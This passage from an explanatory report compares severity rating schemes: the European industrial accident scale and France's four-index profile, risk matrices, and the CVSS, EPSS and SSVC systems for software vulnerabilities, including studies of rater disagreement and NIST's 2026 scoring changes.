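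Any scale that combines several kinds of harm into one level implies exchange rates between them. The alert thresholds for earthquakes, for example, correspond to $1 million per death. It matters whether people can see these rates and argue about them. The French environment ministry complained in a paper in IMPEL's *Lessons learnt from industrial accidents* (2003) that nobody who saw the European scale's single index would realise that it contained a system for weighing different interests against each other.

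### Four indices in place of one

That paper explained why France was changing how it presented the scale. Three very different accidents had all received level 6:

| Accident | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at the AZF factory in Toulouse | 30 deaths, more than 5,000 injured | Not comparable to the *Erika*'s | 15 billion francs (€2.3 billion) |
| Sinking of the oil tanker *Erika* | None known | 300,000 birds and 150 hectares of oyster beds polluted | 1.2 billion francs (€180 million) |
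| Fire at the bank Crédit Lyonnais | 56 people slightly affected by fumes | Not comparable to the *Erika*'s | 1.96 billion francs (€300 million) |

Officials found it hard to explain to journalists and victims' associations why a bank fire that killed nobody had the same rating as the Toulouse explosion. So since 2003, France has published four indices, each from 1 to 6, for dangerous substances, human and social consequences, environmental consequences and economic consequences. The parameters and thresholds stayed the same, so inspectors did not have to re-rate old accidents.

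But Thierry Trouvé, who directed the ministry's work on pollution and risk prevention, said in his opening speech at the same seminar that he would rather have a single indicator for talking to the press after an accident. He regarded INES, which gives one number, as a model for communicating with the public.

The four indices still use the maximum rule within each group, so Flixborough's human index of 6 does not show whether 50 neighbours went to hospital or 50 workers died. The change removed the most contentious comparison, between deaths and euros, but kept the one between employees and the public.

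### Accidents, incidents and notifiable accidents

France also uses the scale to separate accidents from incidents. According to *L'évaluation des accidents potentiellement majeurs*, by BARPI, the bureau that runs the ARIA database, an accident has harmed something that the environmental code protects, such as public health or nature, whereas an incident could have done so. Inspectors classify an event as an accident if it reaches certain levels on at least one parameter. They can also use expert judgement to classify it as an accident when the scale does not cover the harm, for example if smoke or smells bother residents for two hours or more.

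The directive has its own test for which accidents a country must report to the European Commission. Some of the conditions in its *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission* correspond to levels on the scale:

| Any one of these is enough for notification | Level on the European scale |
|---|---|
| A fire, explosion or release involving at least 5% of the directive's upper threshold | 3, if that amount escapes |
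| One death | 2 for an employee, 3 for an outside rescuer, 4 for a member of the public |
| Six people on the site in hospital for at least 24 hours | 3 |
| One person off the site in hospital for at least 24 hours | 3 |

Most of these reporting conditions correspond to level 3, but the death of one employee must be reported even though it is level 2. A release of 2% of the threshold is level 3 but need not be reported if it does no other harm. An accident's level therefore does not settle whether it must be reported, and inspectors have to check the two sets of criteria separately. The directive's criteria also cover harm that the scale does not rate directly, such as damage that crosses a border. Under *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the current version of the law, countries should also report near misses of particular technical interest. A scale based mainly on consequences is little help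 in rating these.

Outside France, the scale has had limited success. The European Commission's *Review of the monitoring system under the Seveso-III-Directive* (2018) notes that the EU does not apply it and that some member states did not know it existed. Others used it for internal studies or to report the social and economic effects of accidents. All the authorities and organisations that described obstacles to using it said that cost information was hard to obtain and doubted that the figures would be comparable.

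### Two accidents under six rules

The maximum rule is one of several ways to combine kinds of harm. An invented pair of accidents shows how much the choice matters:

- An explosion at night destroys €60 million of equipment on a site. Nobody is hurt, and nothing outside is damaged.
- A leak kills 5 employees and puts another 15 in hospital for several days. It pollutes 8 km of river, which costs €0.5 million to clean, and does €5 million of damage on the site.

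If the quantities released were too small to affect either rating, the explosion would have an economic index of 5 on the European scale and no other index. The leak would have an index of 3 for each of its human, environmental and economic consequences.

| Rule | Explosion | Leak | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rule | 5 | 3 | Explosion |
| Sum of the three indices, with equal weights | 5 | 9 | Leak |
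| Conversion to money | €60 million | €22 million | Explosion |
| Healthy life years lost | 0 | About 200 | Leak |
| Risk matrix | Amber | Amber | Neither |
| Profile (human, environmental, economic) | 0, 0, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | No overall ranking |

The money row counts a death as €3 million and a serious injury as €100,000. The life-years row uses an assumed loss of 40 healthy years for each worker who died and about a month for each injured worker. For the matrix, engineers expect an explosion like this once in 300 years and a leak like this once in 30 years.

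**The maximum rule** has the advantage that mild effects in some groups don't offset a severe effect in another. It also works well when information is missing, because one confirmed level 5 harm makes the accident at least level 5 whatever else inspectors find. But the rule ranks this explosion above a leak that killed five people, and would do so even if the leak had reached level 4 in all three groups. Different thresholds could reverse the ranking of this pair, but the rule would still ignore every harm except the worst.

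**A weighted sum** accounts for accidents that do several kinds of harm at once, and people can debate its weights. Here the economic index would need more than three times the weight of the others for the explosion to rank higher. But a weighted sum adds ordinal levels. One worker in hospital, a few hundred metres of polluted riverbank and €100,000 of damage are each level 1, so with equal weights an accident that causes all three scores 3, the same as one that causes five deaths and no other harm. Fitting the formula to expert judgements, as in software vulnerability scoring, can reduce this problem.

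**Conversion to money** gives amounts that analysts can legitimately add across kinds of harm and across accidents, then compare with the cost of preventing the next accident. The prices are explicit, so readers can test them. In this example, the leak is the worse accident if a death is valued at more than about €10.6 million. Conversion is the best rule for deciding how much to spend on safety, provided the data exist.

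In the European Commission's review, only 66 of 258 accident reports from general chemical manufacturers contained any cost information. The reviewers filled gaps in the French data with average costs from a British model: €285 million for an explosion, €171 million for a toxic release and €55 million for a fire. With those averages, the estimated cost would be almost five times the actual cost for the invented explosion and almost eight times for the leak.

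**Healthy life years** combine deaths and injuries without putting a price on either. A lost year counts the same in a rich country as in a poor one. Because the measure counts only deaths and injuries, expensive property cannot make an accident look worse than one that killed people, but the measure also leaves out the explosion and the polluted river. It also gives less weight to the deaths of older people. If each of the five workers had only 15 healthy years left, the loss would be about 75 years instead of about 200.

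### Risk matrices

Engineers using a risk matrix choose one band for severity and one for likelihood, then read a colour off a grid, much as VA hospital staff find a Safety Assessment Code. In the invented example, the explosion has high severity and low likelihood, while the leak is medium on both, and many matrices would colour both amber. Yet with the money values above, the explosion costs €0.2 million a year on average and the leak about €0.7 million.

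The risk analyst Cox criticised matrices in 2008 for this kind of poor resolution, among other faults. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe hazards tend to be unlikely and mild ones likely, because choosing at random would give better rankings.

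Suppose a matrix has two bands for probability, divided at 50%, and two for loss, divided at €50 million. A hazard that is low on both is green, and one that is high on either is amber.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded valve | 60% | €15 million | Amber | €9 million |
| Faulty alarm | 40% | €35 million | Green | €14 million |

The matrix ranks the valve above the alarm, although the alarm's expected loss is about 50% higher. Reversals like this are not rare. For both hazards, the probability (as a decimal) and the loss (in hundreds of millions of euros) add up to 0.75. If that were true of every hazard at the plant, every amber hazard would have a smaller expected loss than every green one, and a manager would do better choosing at random than using the matrix.

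Such a perfect reversal requires a particular pattern of hazards, but the general pattern is common because most industries have many minor faults and few disasters. Cox requires at minimum that every risk in the highest band be larger than every risk in the lowest. A matrix that meets this requirement can still fail to distinguish between hazards in the middle, where managers would need actual estimates of probability and loss.

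The best defence of the matrix is that it is meant for sorting hazards, not measuring them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now. That is reasonable when a team has many hazards, little data and little time, as long as nobody drops a hazard just because it falls slightly below a border. The ministry also accepts one matrix for several kinds of loss if they can be expressed in common terms, such as money. The matrix therefore does not solve the problem of combining kinds of harm, because somebody has to do that before choosing the severity band.

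### Publishing the profile first

Readers of a profile can decide for themselves how to weigh the different kinds of harm. An insurer can look at the economic index and a fisheries agency at the environmental one, and neither has to accept the other's priorities. Readers can still rank some accidents without choosing weights. If a second leak killed ten employees and was otherwise the same as the first, its profile would be 4, 3, 3, and it would clearly be worse.

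The strongest argument for a profile is that anyone can calculate a single index from it, while the reverse is impossible. France can still rate Flixborough as a level 6 accident by taking the highest of its four indices. An authority that had published only the 6 would have to go back to the records to tell people whether the harm was to workers, fish or buildings.

Trouvé's objection remains, because a journalist can't tell from a profile of 3, 3, 3 whether the leak was worse than the explosion. People who need an answer will summarize the profile themselves, perhaps by adding the numbers. Authorities can prevent some of that by publishing a headline level next to the profile and stating the rule behind it. Harms could be measured in money when budgeting for accident prevention, and the headline level could use the maximum rule, while the profile remains the record of what happened.

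Four indices are also a compromise, since a list of 18 ratings would be more informative but few people would read it. Any profile should distinguish "none" from "unknown". One respondent to the European Commission's review pointed out that the European scale shows an unknown cost as no cost. This error often doesn't affect a single index, because another kind of harm has a higher rating, but in a profile it looks like a finding that the accident cost nothing.

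## Scoring by formula: software vulnerabilities

Software engineers grade vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its formula combines their ratings into a score from 0 to 10, whereas inspectors who grade chemical accidents let the worst of 18 ratings decide the level. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security teams, owns CVSS, and a committee of volunteer experts maintains it.

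CVSS rates potential harm. Engineers usually score a flaw when it becomes public, which may be before anyone has exploited it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the base score as a reasonable worst case for an unprotected system. Unless users supply better information, the score also assumes that attackers have a working method of attack, although only 3 to 5% of published flaws have a known one.

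### The version 3.1 formula

Engineers using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) describe a software flaw with eight base metrics. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the number that CVSS version 3.1, from 2019, assigns to each possible rating on these metrics.

| Metric | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
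| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker must be | Any network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; on the machine itself 0.55; physically present 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | No 0.77; yes 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; user 0.62; administrator 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether a user must do something, such as open a file | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |
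| Scope | Whether the attack can cross a security boundary and harm other components | Changes the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | Three metrics: loss of secrecy, of correct data and of access | Total loss 0.56; some loss 0.22; none 0 |

If the attack cannot cross a security boundary, the formula is

Loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × Loss

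Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability

The score is rounded up to one decimal place and cannot exceed 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0. For attacks that cross a boundary, *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, multiplies the total by 1.08 and uses a different impact formula: 7.52 × (Loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Loss − 0.02)^15. It also raises the values for user and administrator privileges to 0.68 and 0.5, respectively.

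Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server, without a password or any action by a user. All three losses are total, so Loss is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, and Impact is 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or more count as "critical", those from 7.0 to 8.9 as "high", those from 4.0 to 6.9 as "medium" and lower ones as "low".

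Small changes to the example give these scores:

| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete control from the internet | 5.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| The same, but a user must open a file | 5.9 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| The same as the first, but the attacker must be on the machine itself, not just on the internet, and already have a user account | 5.9 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| An attacker on the internet can shut the server down but cannot read or change anything | 3.6 | 3.9 | 7.5 |

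The first three flaws do the same damage, and their scores differ only because some attacks are harder to carry out. Ease of attack affects how likely the harm is, so the base score measures more than severity as the Society for Risk Analysis defines the term.

The formula combines three kinds of harm using a method between the maximum rule and a sum. A total loss of one kind contributes 3.6 points, a second adds 1.6 and a third adds 0.7. All three kinds count equally, so a flaw that exposes every patient record in a hospital scores 7.5, the same as one that shuts the hospital's system down. Equivalent flaws in a video game would also score 7.5, because the base metrics do not cover what the software is for.

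### Fitting the formula to expert judgement

The CVSS specification gives no reason for the constants in the formula or for the 15th power. They come from an attempt to reproduce experts' opinions, which Mell and colleagues describe. In 2014 and 2015 the committee and its contractors took these steps:

1. Committee members described a set of real flaws using the metrics.
2. They placed each of these examples in one of five severity levels, from low to critical.
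3. They set target ranges of scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for "high".
4. A team of mathematicians looked for an equation that would put every example in its range.
5. Members checked the scores of some combinations that were not among the examples.

An equation can score all 2,592 possible combinations of metrics, including those no expert has looked at. But the mathematicians could not find one that fitted every example, and the specification allows a score to miss its range by up to 0.5 points. Outsiders cannot repeat the fitting because the specification does not include the underlying data.

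Mell and colleagues therefore tested the equation again for the US standards agency, NIST, in NIST IR 8409. Twelve committee members compared 66 combinations of metrics in pairs and recorded whether the two were equally severe, or one was more severe or much more severe. These 66 covered 90% of the flaws with a version 3.1 score in the US database. A voting procedure merged the 12 rankings into one, with 16 groups of equally severe flaws. The researchers then searched for scores that matched this ranking and were as close as possible to the real ones.

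The real scores differed from those based on the experts' ranking by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations was in the wrong level. It scored 6.8 ("medium"), but the experts' ranking put it at 7.2 ("high"). The maximum difference is less certain than the average. When the researchers left out one expert at a time, the maximum difference averaged 0.52.

The experts disagreed with each other far more than these figures suggest. On average, any two experts differed on 22.5% of the pairs, and for 14.4% of pairs each chose a different flaw as the worse one. One expert repeated the exercise and contradicted the first attempt on 27.9% of pairs. Another had ranked everything backwards, which the researchers noticed because that expert had placed a flaw allowing complete control from the internet among the least severe.

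The test confirms that the equation ranks common flaws in nearly the same order as the people who maintain it do. It provides little evidence about the distances between scores, because the experts gave only an order and a rough "much more", and the researchers chose the numbers to be close to CVSS. The experts were told to ignore existing scores, but they presumably knew many of them, which would have improved the fit. Nobody has formally evaluated the 2,430 other combinations that score above zero.

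The test also does not show that high-scoring flaws do more harm. The committee relied on expert opinion because no "ground truth" was available (NIST, 2022), and an equation that matches the experts perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. The experts who estimated wind speeds for the Enhanced Fujita scale were in a similar position, and radar measurements later suggested that their estimates were too low for strong tornadoes.

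### Ranking by comparison in version 4.0

Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced the fitted equation with a ranking. It has more metrics, and its scores can reflect whether attackers have a working exploit and how an organisation uses the software. The metrics have about 15 million possible combinations, far too many for experts to compare. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how the committee grouped them into 270 sets and scored each set.

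The 270 sets come from six groups of metrics, which CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* lists in tables. Four groups have three levels and the other two have two, giving 3⁴ × 2² = 324 combinations. Of these, 54 are impossible because they require both no high impact on the vulnerable system and a high impact on something the organisation has marked as vital.

Experts compared the sets in pairs, and the committee used the results to rank the sets with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each comparison counts as a match, and the set judged more severe wins. A large gap in Elo points means an expert would very probably call the higher set more severe. With the usual chess settings, a set with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of the time.

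Five of the committee's more than 30 members marked the three boundaries between low, medium, high and critical severity, and the committee averaged their placements. Within each level, it grouped sets with similar Elo points until the groups fitted the available scores, such as the 11 from 9.0 to 10.0. It then made small adjustments so that changing any one metric would change the score.

This method is easier to follow than a formula with a 15th power, and it relies on comparisons by experts, which are easier to make than numerical estimates. But Elo points reflect how consistently experts judge one set worse than another, not how much worse they think it is. The gap between two sets could be larger if every expert thought one was slightly worse than if most thought it was much worse and a few disagreed, so the scores are still best treated as ordinal.

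In version 4.0, the flaw that gives complete control from the internet scores 9.3. An organisation can lower that to 8.7 if a firewall keeps outsiders from reaching the system, and to 7.7 if another defence also detects and blocks the attack. Organisations have to make these adjustments themselves because the vendor doesn't know where its customers have installed the product.

### Severity and risk

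In the best-known criticism of CVSS, *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues object that the version 3 formula turns ordered categories into numbers without justifying the numbers or the arithmetic. As Mell and colleagues summarize the argument, CVSS involves claims like "faster + fastest = 6".

The formula above also equates certain amounts of unrelated things, as the European industrial scale does with deaths and euros. Requiring the attacker to have a user account lowers the score as much as requiring a user to open a file, because both replace 0.85 with 0.62, but there is no evidence that the two obstacles stop equally many attacks.

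Spring was also one of the 12 experts in the NIST test and the second author of its report. In the report, Mell and colleagues accept that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws. The equation then only has to put flaws in the right order, and they found in their test that it roughly does.

The critics also object that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk a flaw poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, an interview with one of Spring's co-authors. The maintainers reply that CVSS measures severity, not risk. That phrase was already a heading in FIRST's guide to version 3.1, and the version 4.0 guide adds that nobody should use the base score alone to assess risk. Version 4.0 also introduced labels that show which metrics a score uses.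 "CVSS-B" scores use only the base metrics. "CVSS-BTE" scores also include threats and the user's environment, and FIRST considers them much closer to risk.

The reply is correct as a definition, but it leaves most of the work to users. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes its own assessments of the base metrics only, so the first score people find is one they should not use alone. Some rules also base decisions directly on that score. For example, FIRST notes in its version 3.1 guide that the payment-card industry's security standard uses a score of 4.0 as the pass/fail line.

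### Probabilities and decision tables

One response is to estimate the likelihood of an attack separately. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, gives the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), a machine-learning model calculates this probability from past attacks and updates it daily to reflect changes such as the appearance of new attack code.

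The first version of EPSS had 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet, while the third had about 1,500. The fifth, released in June 2026, scores more than 318,000 flaws. Its developers report in Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it scored 0.633 on their test of ranking, up from 0.514 for the fourth version. On that test, guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1.

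An EPSS probability does not measure how much damage an attack would do or how many organisations it would reach. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited flaws appeared in attacks on no more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% affected more than one in ten. Multiplying the probability by a CVSS score does not give an expected loss either, because CVSS scores are ordinal.

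The other response is to replace the number with a recommended action. CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Spring worked, developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to do this. An analyst answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is and what an attack could do to people's safety. A decision table then matches the answers to an action. For organisations that install patches, the actions are to defer the fix, schedule it normally, apply it sooner than usual or apply it immediately.

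CERT/CC regards SSVC as a complement to CVSS. It has rewritten the CVSS version 4.0 sets as decision tables, which give the same levels from low to critical without calculating a score. CERT/CC concludes that effective prioritization does not need numerical scores. The tables show only that the CVSS levels can be assigned without scores, not whether those levels put the right flaws first.

SSVC's advantage is that an organisation can see which answer led to an action and change the table if it disagrees. The results still depend on which questions the table weights most heavily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied SSVC to 600 Microsoft flaws and found that the ratings of the exploited ones depended heavily on the answer about the organisation's mission and people's well-being, not on their exploitation.

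### How well high scores predict exploitation

Researchers judge these systems by two measures, which Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, define. Efficiency is the share of prioritized flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that were prioritized. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two policies using attacks over 30 days:

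| Policy | Share of all flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS probabilities | 6% | 47% | Roughly the same |

Fixing a random 50.7% of flaws would cover about 50.7% of the exploited ones, so the CVSS policy did only about 1.5 times as well as chance. The EPSS policy did about 12 times as well as chance. However, EPSS's developers made this comparison, and EPSS is trained on data about past attacks. If attackers mostly exploit the same flaws from one month to the next, much of the task is recognising flaws already under attack.

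In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) set a harder test. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication and excluded flaws already in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. They then took the 5% of flaws that ranked highest under each system and counted how many entered the catalogue in the next 180 days.

| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
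|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each system selected | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later entered the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Expected from random selection | 2 | 0.6 |

CVSS did better than chance in both periods, and EPSS did clearly better than CVSS in the first. The second period has too few exploited flaws to show which did better. The catalogue omits attacks that the government doesn't know about, so both systems may have identified more exploited flaws than the table shows.

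Much of the CVSS result depended on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In the first period, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, the same as the worked example, whose combination of metrics was also the most common in NIST's data. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, so despite its decimals it often behaves like a scale with a few crowded levels. They chose the tied flaws that were published earliest, which decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Other choices could have raised the number of exploited flaws selected from 5 to as many as 9, still well below 16. In the second period, the choice of tie-break could have produced anything from 1 to 5, enough to put CVSS ahead of EPSS or behind it.

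A flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores can move in opposite directions, as they did for CVE-2025-68613. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. By day 30, the researchers were using a different assessor's CVSS score of 8.8, which was too low for the top 5%, while the EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. The flaw entered the catalogue in March 2026. Differences between assessors' CVSS scores are common enough to be the subject of a study, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023).

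Koscinski and colleagues are more critical of EPSS. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 were in the government catalogue, and 12 of those had CVSS scores above 7, while EPSS overwhelmingly gave exploited flaws low scores. The CVSS figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other 587 flaws also scored above 7. Their stronger evidence is that 22.4% of the flaws in the catalogue had no EPSS score before they were known to be exploited, so there was no forecast that could have helped with them.

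In Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, a security team that used both systems together and fixed every flaw on either list from 2025 would have fixed 3,570 flaws. It would still have missed 21 of the 40 that later entered the catalogue.

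## Who assigns the rating and who may change it

The CVSS formula always produces the same score from the same answers, but those answers may come from the company that wrote the faulty software, a government analyst or an outside researcher. These raters know different things about the flaw, and some would prefer a low score.

### Four arrangements

Across the fields that use severity scales there are four main arrangements, sometimes in combination.

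| Arrangement | Example | Speed | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating by the responsible party | A software company scores a flaw in its own product | Fast; the score can come out with the news of the flaw | Knows the product best, including unpublished details | Strong; a high score is bad publicity |
| Rating by a public authority | The US National Weather Service rates a tornado | Days to months | Trained staff who apply the same rules to every case | Usually weak |
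| Independent investigation | The US National Transportation Safety Board examines the near-landing at San Francisco | Slow | Specialists with access to records and witnesses | Weakest; the board runs neither airlines nor air traffic control |
| Calculation from published data | NASA and the European Space Agency calculate an asteroid's Palermo value | Soon after each new set of observations | Built into the formula, which may fit unusual cases badly | Little room to shade a result that others can recalculate |

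All of these have exceptions. Under INES, countries rate events on their own territory, and a high rating may embarrass the regulator that supervised the plant. Independent investigators need somebody to tell them about an event in time. Nobody did at San Francisco, and they lost the cockpit recording. Calculating a rating leaves the judgement to whoever designed the formula. The two space agencies got nearly the same Palermo value for asteroid 2024 YR4, but both relied on an estimate of the background risk that may be too high.

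### The end of routine second scores

Until recently, many software flaws had two raters. The first was the body that registered the flaw and gave it an identifier. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports 458 such bodies by mid-2025. Software vendors are the largest group, and the others include security researchers, open-source projects and "bug bounty" platforms, which often reward people for finding flaws. The second rater was NIST, whose analysts added their own score in the US National Vulnerability Database even if the flaw already had one.

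On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely add its own score if the registering body had supplied one. Users can still request a NIST score by email. Flaws outside NIST's priority criteria stay in the database, but NIST analysts do not immediately add anything to their entries.

NIST's stated reason was the number of submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. Government inspectors projected a little over 60,000 new flaws for 2026, but *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by November.

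Those inspectors blamed the backlog on management as well as volume. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), it began in February 2024, when NIST let the contract for its analysts lapse. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had paid for about half of the database, also stopped contributing. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

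The inspectors thought most second scores duplicated the first. Nearly 80% of the bodies that register flaws supplied scores, and CISA scored the flaws that arrived without one. Thirteen days before the announcement, the inspectors sent NIST a draft recommending fewer scores.

They estimated that NIST could put about $800,000 to better use over two years. That is about $400,000 a year, or roughly 5% of the database's 2023 funding. This is a modest gain for dropping a routine check on scores that vendors assign to their own products. Dropping the check also moves work to users. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) advises security teams to compare several sources and standardise their own scoring.

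NIST can still overrule a registering body's score. It told the inspectors that it may add its own score when the existing one clearly conflicts with the CVSS rules or public information. But someone has to notice the conflict first, and NIST's analysts will now look at fewer flaws.

The NVD audits registering bodies and grades them by how closely their answers match its own. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) gives GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a match rate of 81.9%. This is consistent with 262 matches out of 320 answers, eight for each of 40 flaws. A body that reaches 95% gets the top grade, and NIST then treats its data like that of NIST's own analysts and audits the body less often. A body that falls short of its grade can lose it 30 days after the first failure.

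These audits measure agreement with NIST, not accuracy. For one flaw, GitHub had said that an attack would be complex. NIST's analyst found no sign of the conditions that would make it complex and marked a mismatch, but GitHub may have known something it had not published. A registering body that wants the top grade therefore has a reason to publish more or to answer as NIST would.

NIST is also considering automation. In August 2026 it asked the public which parts of the work AI could do and which parts people should review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*.

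### How consistently people apply CVSS

The value of a second score depends on how much raters disagree. The inspectors tested this by having three of their cybersecurity specialists score a random sample of flaws, with two independently rating each one. Of the 69 flaws they were able to analyse, the two raters gave identical sets of answers for only 8 (12%).

That figure makes agreement look worse than it is, because a difference on just one of the eight answers counts as a failure. If two raters agreed on each answer 77% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all eight about 12% of the time (0.77⁸). GitHub and NIST, which agreed on 82% of individual answers, did only slightly better.

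The inspectors concluded that a second score adds little because it depends on who does the scoring and what they know. NIST disagreed. Its analysts train for several months and double-check their scores, so one team can rate different vendors' products by the same standard. NIST has the better argument if users want to compare products, since inconsistent scores from hundreds of registering bodies are hard to rank. Its argument is weaker for a single flaw whose vendor has information that NIST lacks.

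Wunder and colleagues studied the problem on a larger scale by asking 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each. One was a website flaw that lets an attacker store malicious code on a page, where it runs in the browser of anyone who visits. CVSS raters have to decide whether such an attack needs a user to do something. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as doing something, but only 58% of participants counted it. Answering yes can lower a score from 9.8 to 8.8.

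Participants were also divided about whether an attack could cross a security boundary. One said, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For all five flaws where the researchers examined this question, about 60% said no and 40% said yes.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% had never read them.

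Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, which shows no clear direction. The two percentages are consistent, because if each rating has a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people who repeat two ratings will change at least one.

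Participants would probably change fewer ratings for ordinary flaws. The researchers chose two of the four flaws in the follow-up because participants had disagreed about them more than about similar ones. The other two were missing precautions that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities. Even so, people who contradict their own earlier ratings this often cannot be expected to agree with each other.

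### NIST's scores against those of registering bodies

Zhang and colleagues compared scores that people had assigned in their regular work. They found 44,180 flaws that both NIST and a registering body had rated under CVSS version 3 by January 2025. The two scores differed for 61% of the nearly 44,000 flaws they could analyse in detail. The scorers disagreed most about how complex an attack would be, whether it required a user to do something, and how much damage would follow.

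Some registering bodies disagreed with NIST much more often than others. Oracle, a large software company, agreed with NIST most closely. VulDB, a vulnerability database, typically differed from NIST on three of the eight answers.

To find out why, the researchers sent examples to NIST and six registering bodies, then discussed the replies with seven more experts from the CVSS committee. They identified eight causes:

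- Three involve missing information. Descriptions can be too short, registering bodies may know things that NIST does not, and some bodies explain only their unusual answers.
- Three involve interpretation. The CVSS rules are ambiguous in places, raters classify the underlying weakness differently, and a flaw with several routes of attack can get a different score for each.
- Some people submit wrong or incomplete data.
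- Some differences are correct. A company that distributes Linux with extra protections switched on can reasonably rate a flaw lower than the people who wrote the original code.

These are the raters' own explanations, and the study does not measure how often each applies.

The flaw CVE-2019-5736 shows several of the causes. It lets an attacker break out of a container, a sealed-off environment for running software, and take over the machine. Four organisations rated it, and the researchers also asked for ratings from two analysts who had carried out the attack. The scores below come from putting their answers into the CVSS formula.

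| Rater | Is the attack complex? | Access needed beforehand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and Canonical | No | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | Yes | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | Yes | User | 7.5 |
| Analysts who carried out the attack | No | Administrator | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the analysts arrived at the same score for different reasons, so raters can disagree even when their scores match. The analysts said the attack required administrator rights inside the container, a requirement nobody else had recorded.

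Matching scores may not be independent either. The odds that a vendor and NIST disagreed were about 2.7 times as high when the vendor scored first as when NIST did, probably because vendors often adopt a score that NIST has already published.

Disagreement seems to have fallen since. Before February 2025, 48% of registering bodies typically differed from NIST on at least one answer, and from then until March 2026 only 16% did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions may have helped. However, they counted a flaw as agreement if only the registering body had scored it, and in June 2025 NIST informally began skipping flaws that somebody else had scored. Some of the fall is therefore probably due to NIST scoring fewer flaws.

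### Provisional ratings and revision

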